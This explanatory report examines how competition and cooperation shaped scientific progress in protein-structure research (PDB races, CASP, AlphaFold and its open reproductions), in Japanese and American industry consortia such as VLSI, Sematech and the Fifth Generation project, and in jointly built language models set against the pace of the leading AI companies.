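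No company raced to complete these regions, and the work took 19 years after the 2003 announcement. But the main obstacle was technical, so a rival would probably have made little difference until sequencing machines improved. Two competing companies, Pacific Biosciences and Oxford Nanopore, developed the machines that the open consortium used.

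## Protein structures: racing, quality and shared AI models

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids that fold into particular shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs can attach to it. Since 1971 biologists have collected these shapes, or structures, in a free public database called the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Economists have used its records to measure how racing affects the quality of research. Google's laboratory DeepMind also used the database to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

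### How racing affects quality

For decades, scientists found protein structures mainly by X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out where the atoms are from how the rays scatter. Teams usually keep this work secret, because the first to publish gets the most credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested whether teams rush the structures that matter most.

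Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the PDB. To measure importance using only what scientists could have known in advance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure within three years, based on the type of protein, its organism, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rank. The table compares structures at the 90th percentile of this predicted ranking with structures at the 10th.

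| Outcome | How Hill and Stein measured it | Important structures compared with less important ones |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether a second team had deposited the same or a very similar protein before the PDB released the first team's | 10% were in a race, compared with 6% |
| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months faster |
| Quality | An index of sharpness, fit to the data and implausible bond angles | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

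If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations moves an average structure to about the bottom quarter. The speed measure leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, which is often the slowest step. An unusual strength of the competition measure is that the PDB also keeps the work of teams that lost the race.

The quality gap might exist partly because important proteins are harder to work on. Large proteins are generally harder, but adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about 10%. The same senior scientists also did worse work on their more important proteins, so careless people choosing popular topics are not the only cause.

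A better check comes from the structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded groups inspired by the Human Genome Project. From about 2000 they set out to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, including unfashionable ones. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the study, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less to lose by coming second. If difficulty explained the whole gap in quality between less and more important proteins, the gap should have been just as large for the consortia. It was about a quarter of a standard deviation for the consortia and a further 0.4 standard deviations for the other laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the extra 0.4 to racing and consider it a conservative estimate, since consortium scientists may race a little too.

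The consortia were also faster, depositing a structure 0.6 years after collecting the data, on average, compared with 1.7 years for other laboratories. The consortia chose simpler proteins, which explains some of the difference, but other laboratories also tended to hold a structure back until they had drafted a paper. Competition for credit made those laboratories hurry on important proteins, but it also gave them a reason to delay sharing any structure.

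Hill and Stein then ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, telling some that a rival was probably working on the same project and others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and planned slightly fewer checks. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. These are stated plans, but they suggest that racing can save a lot of time with a modest loss of care.

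Whether faster but rougher work is worthwhile depends on how easily others can improve it. In an example from Hill and Stein, a careful team takes a year to produce a sharp structure, and a hasty team takes six months to produce a blurred one. Anyone who wants the sharp version must then grow a new crystal and spend another year. The field gets a blurred structure six months earlier but a sharp one six months later, after 18 months of work instead of 12.

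A rough structure is enough for some purposes, but designing a drug usually requires detail down to 2.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35% of the structures from outside the consortia fell short of that. Later teams repeated the work and closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. The higher figure includes repeats that did not improve quality, and both figures assume that a careful first attempt would have made the repeat unnecessary. Hill and Stein do not conclude that science needs less competition overall, because rivalry may also make people work harder.

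### What second place costs

How much scientists rush should depend on what they lose by finishing second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss in 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's came out, so both teams had done the work and differed mainly in timing.

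The losing papers were 2.6% less likely to be published and nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations, so the loser got 44% of the pair's total. In many models of research races, the loser gets nothing. Losing also reduced citations to the scientists' later work by 20%, and by 34% for newcomers.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected.

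| | PDB records | Scientists' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after a team submits its paper | 3% | 27% |
| Chance that the beaten team still publishes | 85% | 67% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 21% | 59% |

A scientist deciding whether to spend another month on a structure weighs the improvement against the risk of being beaten. The expected loss, which is the chance of losing multiplied by the share of citations lost, is about 0.6% on the recorded figures and 16% on the scientists' own estimates. Scientists therefore have much less reason to rush than they believe. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that they "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not." Better information might reduce the rush without any agreement between rivals, although newcomers lose more than the average.

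Another remedy is to increase the reward for finishing second. Some journals now promise to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has recently published the same result.

Structural biologists once had an informal agreement too. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it to finish. Hill and Stein point out that this made sense because a second team adds little after crystallisation, when the work depends mostly on care. Several teams are useful before then because growing the crystal involves a lot of luck. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

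### A contest with hidden answers

Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids would avoid the need for crystals. Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have not yet made public, and the organisers release only the sequences. Teams submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results.

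Competitors cannot look up the answers, which are not yet public. According to CASP (2026), assessors cannot compete in the part they judge, and teams must describe their methods to speak at the conference. The contest therefore gives competitors a reason to share some of what they learn. It also relies on experimenters, who donated 1,300 test structures over the first sixteen rounds, according to CASP's call for new structures.

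The main score for single-protein predictions runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted backbone matches the real one. In 2020 the best predictions had a median score above 90, largely because of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, write that AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

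DeepMind contributed money, computing power and a new design, but AlphaFold 2 also needed public data. It learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) and searched public databases for related proteins in other species. These related proteins are useful because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often close to each other in the folded protein. Redoing the roughly 129,000 X-ray structures in the PDB by 2018 would cost about $15 billion, at $120,000 each, and probably no company would have paid that much for training data.

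Competing laboratories used to delay releasing their data, until a campaign by the PDB in 1998 led the US National Institutes of Health and the journals *Nature* and *Science* to require deposits before publication. Other journals soon followed. Much of AlphaFold 2's training data was therefore available because these rules required laboratories to share it.

Like proteins, RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, folds into complicated shapes. AI methods still predict its structures no better than traditional methods do, and both do badly when there is no similar structure to copy. The PDB contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and talent and computing power have not yet made up for the shortage. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason AI has not done better, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

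Academic groups might have reached similar accuracy without DeepMind, but nobody knows when. In July 2021 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. By then DeepMind had shown that the problem was solvable and had outlined its method at the CASP conference.

### Catching up with AlphaFold

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and model weights in July 2021, but not the code for training it. The OpenFold consortium, in which academic groups and companies develop open tools together, wrote its own training code. By 2022 it had trained a version from scratch that matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. It published the work in *Nature Methods* in 2024.

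AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, was harder to copy. DeepMind and its drug-development sister company, Isomorphic Labs, published it in May 2024 with a limited web service and no code. After protests from scientists, DeepMind released the code that November, but it gives the weights only to approved academic users. The restrictions still affect models derived from AlphaFold 3. *Blitz* (2026) describes faster versions of AlphaFold 3 and of an open model, Boltz-2, with plans to release the weights of the faster Boltz-2 to everyone but withhold those derived from AlphaFold 3.

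Other teams built their own versions from the published description.

| Model | Developer | Release | Months after AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, an American start-up | September 2024 | 4 |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | 6 |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok | January 2025 | 8 |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold consortium | October 2025 | 17 |
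| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 |

The 2024 contest compared AlphaFold 3 with entries from teams around the world, but it was held before these models came out. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that a public system called Yang-Server did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and groups of proteins that bind together. AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat every entrant at predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. On single proteins, a free service running AlphaFold 2 had the same median score as AlphaFold 3, though it made more bad predictions.

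These results do not show that academics had overtaken DeepMind independently, because DeepMind had given competitors much of what they needed by releasing AlphaFold 2. Yang-Server used AlphaFold methods, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that most groups relied on AlphaFold for protein complexes. The leading groups improved on its default predictions by preparing better inputs and generating many more candidates. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that this kind of mass sampling was enough for AlphaFold 2 to match AlphaFold 3 on complexes.

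The most direct comparison of the later reproductions with AlphaFold 3 comes from ByteDance, which developed one of them. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance says its Protenix-v1 is the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests with the same cutoff date for training data, a similar model size and the same computing budget for predictions. The cutoff date matters because later training data may include the answers to the tests. CASP will provide a more independent check when it publishes the results of its 2026 round, due just before its conference opens on 30 November.

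If ByteDance's claim holds up, open developers took less than two years to match AlphaFold 3, whose owner withheld the code. The quickest were separate companies and a university group that published their models. The formal consortium, OpenFold, was slower, but its work helped others. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) credits the AlphaFold, Protenix and OpenFold teams for their code and, in some cases, training data. Open models that match AlphaFold 3 may still trail the best system in 2026, since drug companies have good reason to keep better models private.

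### Comparing protein models with general AI

Hill and Stein's results support the prediction that racing makes developers less careful, although their study measured research quality, not safety. Hill and Stein expect the same pattern in fields where people agree on which projects matter, coming second is costly and quality depends on steady work. AI companies probably meet the first two conditions, and much safety testing is steady work. But a scientist can replace a poor protein structure with a better one, whereas a company may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous model.

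The conditions that helped open developers catch up with AlphaFold are less common in general AI. CASP let every team see how far behind it was by scoring predictions against answers that nobody could have trained on. Developers of general models often test them on public questions that may have leaked into the training data, and no single score covers everything that users want. A cooperative project would therefore find it harder to show that it had caught up.

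Developers of open protein models could also train on much the same data as DeepMind. General AI companies can all use public web pages, but they also collect private data from customers, contractors and their own models. The shared data in biology has gaps too, because drug companies hold many unpublished structures of proteins bound to possible drugs. In 2024, two of these companies gave CASP four sets of these structures for testing.

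Protein models are also relatively cheap to train. Protenix-v1 has 368 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while large general models have hundreds of billions or more. Training the original AlphaFold 2 took 11 days, and a paper cited in *SimpleFold* (2025) reports cutting this to 67 hours. A university group with outside support can afford to train such a model, and to try again if the first attempt fails. A group may understand the method behind a frontier model but lack the computing power to reproduce it.

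## Industry consortia: chips and the Fifth Generation computer

Japan twice persuaded rival computer companies to do research together. The VLSI project (1976–80) developed better ways of making computer chips, and many people in Japan and abroad credited it with helping the country catch up with the United States. The Fifth Generation project (1982–93) tried to build computers that could reason, but found few customers. Fear of Japan led American and British governments and companies to set up their own cooperative programmes. Most of these programmes left their members free to compete for customers.

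### Five rivals in one laboratory

In 1975 a rumour spread in Japan that IBM, which dominated the world computer market, would launch a "future system" by 1980. It would use very large scale integration (VLSI) chips, which would hold far more components than any then on sale. Leaders of Japan's ruling party wanted the country's computer makers to respond together. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) reports that the companies opposed the idea, and even the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was sceptical. The companies joined because they wanted the subsidies.

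The project cost about ¥70 billion ($288 million) over four years, including about ¥30 billion in interest-free government loans. Its members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, which sold competing chips and computers. About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from these companies, worked in a joint laboratory on basic techniques that every member would need. The companies developed applications in two separate groups, one with Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other with NEC and Toshiba. The groups' laboratories were spread across company sites and exchanged little information.

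Cooperation started slowly. The companies argued for about half a year over where to put the joint laboratory and spent about a year choosing research topics. Each company supplied a leader for one of the laboratory's six teams, a government laboratory supplied the sixth leader, and every team mixed staff from different companies. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the project, went drinking with the researchers as often as he could so that they would get to know one another. He left their employers to judge their performance because he feared they would otherwise feel cut off from their companies.

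By 1980 the joint laboratory had built three kinds of machine that used electron beams to draw circuit lines a micrometre wide or less. Its researchers had also worked out how traces of carbon and oxygen affect silicon. The whole project filed more than 1,000 patent applications, 16% of them for joint inventions by people from different companies. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70–80% to about 50%. Yasuo Tarui, who ran the joint laboratory, said that Japan had caught up with IBM in chip technology and overtaken it in electron beams.

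Tarui was judging his own project, and Sakakibara relied largely on participants and their records. Sakakibara also estimates that the project's average annual spending was two or three times what the five companies might otherwise have spent on chip research, so extra funding could explain much of the progress. When Japan's chip industry slumped in the 1990s, the government tried to repeat the success with what Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, calls an "armada" of similar projects, but Japanese companies went on losing market share.

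The rumour that started the project was also out of date. IBM had cancelled its Future System in 1975, though it continued to develop better chips. The supposed rival product, like the German atomic bomb, gave supporters of a joint effort a strong argument.

### Sematech changes direction

Japan overtook the United States as the leading chip producer in 1985. Two years later, 14 American companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called Sematech, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. Its annual budget was about $200 million, and the Department of Defense paid nearly half. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent engineers to Sematech's laboratory in Austin, Texas, for up to 30 months.

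Sematech, which did not design or sell chips, originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in its own laboratory, building an advanced production line and developing manufacturing methods. In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. This threatened the suppliers' survival, so Sematech began paying them to improve their machines. By 1991 about half its budget went to outside work, mostly contracts with suppliers, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Sematech was then using only about 60% of its production line's capacity. The auditors concluded that a better initial study would have directed money to suppliers sooner and might have led to a cheaper production line.

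The new direction probably made cooperation easier. Members competed to sell chips, but they all bought equipment and wanted it to work. Some discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets while struggling with the same manufacturing problems. In GAO's interviews, executives at 23 of 26 supplier companies said their relations with Sematech's members had improved.

LSI Logic and Micron left Sematech in 1992 and Harris left in 1993, complaining that it had stopped developing ways to make advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies. Smaller companies objected to the $1 million minimum fee. Sematech had also required suppliers to wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help, but it dropped this rule in 1991 after protests.

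Sematech's first goal was for American industry to regain world leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. That year the auditors expected American companies only to match Japan in equipment, and Japanese factories still got a higher share of working chips from their production. American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s, and Sematech often received part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow point to other possible causes, including a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

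### Less research or less duplication?

Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at 71 American companies between 1970 and 1993, including six Sematech members. They adjusted for each company's usual spending, its age and changes across the industry. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. Using a figure of 1.4 points, they estimated that the members in their sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991 and would have spent $2.5 billion without Sematech. That is a fall of about 12% for the members and 9% for all the companies in the sample.

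Lower spending need not mean slower progress. Suppose 14 companies would each spend $1 million testing the same machine. If Sematech tests it once for $1 million and shares the results, total spending falls from $14 million to $1 million, and every company learns just as much. Irwin and Klenow believe that savings of this kind explain most of the fall in members' spending. They also considered whether Sematech committed its members to more research of the kind that also benefits competitors, but that should have raised spending.

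The spending figures cannot show whether the companies learned as much as before. Irwin and Klenow also looked at labour productivity, but the numbers varied too much to show whether Sematech had an effect. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed that better production methods had saved it $200–300 million, but one member's own estimate is weak evidence about the whole consortium.

Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* found serious problems with Irwin and Klenow's spending estimate. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the headings on two sets of results, and at least one figure was wrong by a factor of 100. Their sample also included 12 companies that did not directly make or design chips. When Flamm and Wang corrected the sample and extended it to 1998, several estimates still showed members spending less, but with large margins of error. The estimates designed to remove a known statistical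 bias showed no clear effect for most of the period.

Flamm and Wang also argue that a fall in spending would not prove that companies were avoiding duplication. Companies that plan their research together may choose to do less of it when little of each company's work leaks to the others, as in the spillover models. Shared research can also make further work more attractive. If Sematech halves the cost of three preliminary steps, a company may start a project of its own that it would otherwise have rejected.

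Members kept Sematech going after the subsidies ended in 1996 and contributed more than they had before, which is better evidence that they found it useful. In 1999 it became International Sematech, with five foreign companies among its 13 members. This supports Irwin and Klenow's view that companies have their own reasons to share research that saves them money, though it doesn't show that they would have founded Sematech without public help.

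### Which consortia worked best

A single consortium cannot show which features matter, so in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 government-sponsored consortia that Japanese companies formed between 1980 and 1992. (This is Mariko Sakakibara, not the Kiyonori Sakakibara who wrote about the VLSI project.) They counted each company's patents in the technologies its consortium worked on, before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar companies that had not joined.

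Patenting rose among both participants and non-participants after a consortium started, which suggests that governments often picked fields that were already growing. It still rose more among participants, and in the strictest comparison, based on American patents, joining a consortium raised a company's patenting by about 5%.

Part of the benefit appeared late. Patents from the joint research usually belonged to the consortium, so a company had a reason to hold back a good idea until the project ended. Participants' lead over other companies shrank six to eight years after the start, when many projects were finishing, and then grew again. Companies also ran their own parallel research when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising.

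| Feature of the consortium | How Branstetter and Sakakibara measured it | Association with members' patents |
|---|---|---|
| Potential spillovers | How closely members' existing patents covered the same fields | Clearly positive |
| Basic research | Research managers' descriptions of the project | Clearly positive |
| Competition between members | How often members sold products in the same markets, out of 591 markets | Usually negative, but uncertain |
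| Budget | Money spent on the project | Small or unclear |

In two of their estimates, consortia whose members' technologies overlapped by one standard deviation more than average had roughly 10 to 14% more patents. This fits d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's prediction that joint planning increases research when ideas spread easily. Consortia whose members' products overlapped more had about 4 to 8% fewer patents in the same estimates, but this effect disappeared in some other tests.

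Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that budgets may have had a weak effect because a consortium's design matters more than its funding. But they did not know exactly how each consortium divided its money, so errors in the data could also explain the weak effect.

Patents are an imperfect measure of progress because they leave out much of what Sematech was trying to achieve, such as more reliable machines and common standards. About 80% of Sematech's research money went to projects expected to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. A consortium like this could be valuable to its members and still do badly on Branstetter and Sakakibara's measure.

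Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) found in *Japanese Research Consortia* that companies that joined Japanese consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it. Public subsidies and different kinds of projects may explain the contrast with Sematech.

### The Fifth Generation computer

MITI wanted its next large project to do original research instead of catching up with foreign technology. Computer historians count four generations of hardware, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth would be computers that could understand speech, translate languages and answer questions by reasoning. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who evaluated the project, recalled that it also aimed to raise Japan's prestige and answer the charge that the country only used knowledge from abroad.

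The project's researchers bet at the start on logic programming and parallel machines. In *logic programming*, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and rules that define a grandmother, it can deduce that Anna is Clara's grandmother. *Parallel machines* have many processors working at once. They seemed to suit logic programming because a computer can often follow several possible lines of reasoning at the same time.

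In 1982 MITI and the participating companies set up a central institute, ICOT, staffed mainly by young engineers on loan from the companies. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the project employed around 100 engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion ($417 million). That was about ¥5 billion a year, less than a third of the VLSI project's annual budget. IBM alone was spending billions of dollars a year on research and development by the late 1980s.

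ICOT delivered much of the technology it had planned. Its engineers built computers designed for logic programming, first with one processor and later with hundreds. They wrote a parallel programming language and an operating system, and tried them on legal reasoning, genetics and chip design. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the project for showing that logic could guide the design of both machines and software, and for the enormous gains it achieved by using many processors.

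Bibel was one of several outside experts who presented evaluations at a 1992 workshop, and many of them had a stake in the field. Shapiro wrote that members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge MITI to extend it. Their praise is good evidence that ICOT had advanced logic programming, but weaker evidence that the money was well spent.

The computers never did what the public had expected. They could reason quickly from rules, but people had to write the rules, and nobody knew how to write enough of them to cover ordinary speech or common sense. Companies in other countries had the same trouble with *expert systems*, programs that imitated specialists by following rules. These were expensive to maintain and often failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen.

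The hardware lost its advantage too. When the project began, ICOT's machines ran logic programs faster than ordinary computers, but mass-produced microprocessors improved quickly because manufacturers could spread the cost of new designs over millions of sales. By the late 1980s a general-purpose workstation could run many AI programs about as well as a specialised machine, and could also do other work. American companies that sold specialised AI computers collapsed for the same reason. Most buyers wanted personal computers, networks and ordinary business software.

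Special hardware also kept other researchers out. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, another of the 1992 evaluations, observed that most of ICOT's software ran only on its own machines, so few outsiders could try it or suggest improvements. ICOT gave some machines to other institutions, but they made little use of them. MITI released the software to the public in 1992, near the end of the project. Releasing it earlier on standard computers might have spread the ideas further, though it wouldn't have created demand for ICOT's machines.

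Engineers who returned to their companies took their training with them. The economist Thayer Watkins, drawing on a June 1992 *New York Times* article, writes that the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of people in advanced computer science. Parallel computing turned out to be the better of the two bets. Modern AI models run on many processors, but they learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules.

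### The programmes Japan provoked

Japan announced its plans at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and foreign computer scientists warned their governments that their countries could lose the computer industry as they had lost much of consumer electronics. Within two years the United States and Britain had three large programmes between them.

| Programme | Organisation | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
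| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States, from 1982 | Consortium of competing companies with a central laboratory in Austin | Members' fees, tens of millions of dollars a year | Useful software and chip-design tools, but no lasting American lead that people trace to it; members voted to close it in 2000 |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States, 1983–93 | Defense Department contracts with separate universities and companies | About $1 billion | Better speech recognition, parallel computers and experimental self-driving vehicles, but no general machine intelligence |
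| Alvey Programme, Britain, 1983 to the late 1980s | Joint projects between companies and universities | About £350 million, including £200 million from government | Stronger research ties, but no revival of the British computer industry |

William Norris, head of the computer maker Control Data, brought the companies behind MCC together in 1982. He argued that no single American firm except IBM could match Japan's research spending. IBM did not join. MCC's members worried about antitrust law, because a company that lost a private suit could owe three times the damage it had caused.

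Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which limited antitrust damages to the actual harm if the partners had notified the government of their venture. The Act later covered Sematech, which Flamm and Wang consider perhaps the most significant private research consortium formed in the almost two decades after the Act passed.

MCC had more trouble than Sematech getting its results used. It hired many of its researchers from outside its member companies, partly because its first director, Admiral Bobby Inman, rejected many of the people they offered. These researchers did not have colleagues at a member company waiting for their results, and the companies often lacked staff who could turn the results into products. The VLSI project and Sematech relied more on engineers who would return to their companies afterwards. MCC's best-known AI project, Cyc, tried to give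 a computer common sense by having people write down millions of everyday facts and rules. Cyc became a separate company in the mid-1990s.

Strategic Computing was less cooperative than the others. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, chose the goals, but the teams it paid remained separate and sometimes competed. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. By the late 1980s the vehicle could follow roads slowly, but it struggled with shadows and rough ground. In speech recognition, DARPA had rival teams test their programs on the same recordings, which let them see which methods worked. CASP later took a similar approach to predicting protein structures.

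The Alvey Programme was closest to the Japanese model because it required companies to work with other companies or with universities. It helped with technology as far as research funding could, but Britain's computer makers were also short of customers and capital. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies whose joint research had alarmed the British, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

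Fear of the Fifth Generation therefore led other countries to spend more on research than Japan spent on the project itself. Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much, although DARPA also had military reasons for it. But competition between countries did little to widen the range of approaches to machine intelligence. The Fifth Generation, MCC, Alvey and much of Strategic Computing all relied heavily on rules that people wrote by hand. Neural networks, which later proved far more successful, received much less money. This concentration resembles the crowding in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, but fashion among AI researchers was probably enough to cause it.

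ICOT's failure in the market is poor evidence that cooperation held AI back, because private companies and rival governments made much the same mistake. Cooperation may have made that mistake harder to correct, since ICOT had committed itself to logic programming for a decade and built its machines around it. DARPA could change direction more easily by ending some contracts and starting others. In 1987 it sharply cut spending on expert systems but kept funding parallel computers and speech recognition.

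The chip consortia had an easier goal. Their members already knew they needed finer circuits and better equipment, and they could tell within a few years whether a new machine worked in their factories. The Fifth Generation's planners had to guess in 1981 what kind of computer people would want in the 1990s.

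## Jointly built language models and the pace of the leading companies

Competing companies build the most capable large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Universities, public laboratories and smaller companies have also built language models together. None of these joint models came close to the best company models of its time, but most of the projects had small budgets and were not trying to build the most capable model.

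### How fast the leaders move

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its own field.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. If that continues, a joint project that takes three years to organise itself and train a model would have to score about 42 points above today's best model to match the leading model when it finishes.

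OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the top position, for a median of about seven weeks each, according to Epoch AI. Companies often overtook their own earlier models. Based on scores as of September 2026, the lead passed from one company to another nine times in that period, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these leads were smaller than the margin of error. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

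### BLOOM: a thousand contributors

The BigScience workshop ran from May 2021 to the summer of 2022. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, organised it with French public computing centres, and more than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries took part, many as volunteers. Their model, BLOOM, handled 46 human languages and had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

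About 30 working groups worked on topics such as data, model design, testing and ethics. Chairs organised each group's work, and people could join several groups. A much smaller team of engineers ran the training. France contributed about a million hours of processor time on a public supercomputer, worth an estimated €3 million. That was enough to train the full model only once, so the design group compared its options on small models first.

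A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. By this estimate, training BLOOM on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Training GPT-3 two years earlier took about 3.1 × 10²³.

When Stanford researchers compared models in 2022, BLOOM answered 30% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-3 scored 42%, and a newer OpenAI model scored 57%. The exam was in English, which made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text. Meta built OPT on its own to match GPT-3, and it scored 32%, so joint projects were not the only ones to produce weak models.

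BLOOM was also too large for its training data. In late March 2022, a few weeks after BLOOM's training began, DeepMind published evidence that models should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while BLOOM had about two. By DeepMind's rule, a model with about 57 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, would have made better use of the same compute. DeepMind followed the rule in training its model Chinchilla, with about 1.5 times as much compute as BLOOM. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the same exam in DeepMind's tests.

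OpenAI and Meta had made the same mistake, but they could correct it in their next models. BigScience had already spent its grant and never trained a larger successor.

### Apertus, OpenEuroLLM and Project Tapestry

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Training therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 16 times as many as for BLOOM, and was done on a public supercomputer. The wider Swiss AI Initiative, which also funds other research, received about 20 million francs.

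In its developers' tests, Apertus roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in July 2024, on general knowledge and common sense, but was weaker at mathematics and programming. Epoch's index gives Llama 3.1 70B a score of 125 but does not include Apertus. If Apertus were as good as Llama, it would have been about 25 points behind GPT-5, the leader in September 2025, and roughly level with the original GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier.

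Compute for the final training run does not explain this gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third less than Apertus, to train V3.2-Exp, which was released in the same month and scored 145. But DeepSeek trained its model to reason, which Apertus's developers had not yet done. The Swiss team also left out text from websites that had asked AI developers not to collect it, including text gathered before the request, and devoted about 40% of the data to languages other than English. These choices served public aims that do not count toward the index score.

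OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 and has about 20 partners, including universities, companies and supercomputing centres. It plans open models for all the official languages of the European Union. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years, of which the EU pays about €20 million. The project also gets time on public supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic offer junior researchers roughly $350,000 a year. At that rate, a year of OpenEuroLLM's budget would pay about 40 of them. In 2025 the project released models of about 2 billion parameters, which did not compete with GPT-5 and were meant mainly for comparing training data in different languages.

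Pooling resources did not eliminate duplicate work either. Another publicly funded European group, EuroLLM, had released a 9-billion-parameter model for the same languages two months before OpenEuroLLM began.

Project Tapestry is more ambitious. The AI Alliance, a non-profit association that IBM and Meta started in 2023, launched it with a workshop in Paris in May 2026. In a press release the next month, the AI Alliance (2026) said Tapestry would build "frontier-capability AI" by bringing together more data, talent and resources than any single organisation has. BharatGen, an Indian AI developer, will help lead the work on multi-site training, and two Vietnamese organisations are involved. A central team would develop a base model. Partners would continue training it on data they keep private, then send improvements back.

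These are the organisers' own claims about a project in its early stages. The announcement gives no budget, amount of compute, release date or scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released ten days earlier, scored 162 on the index.

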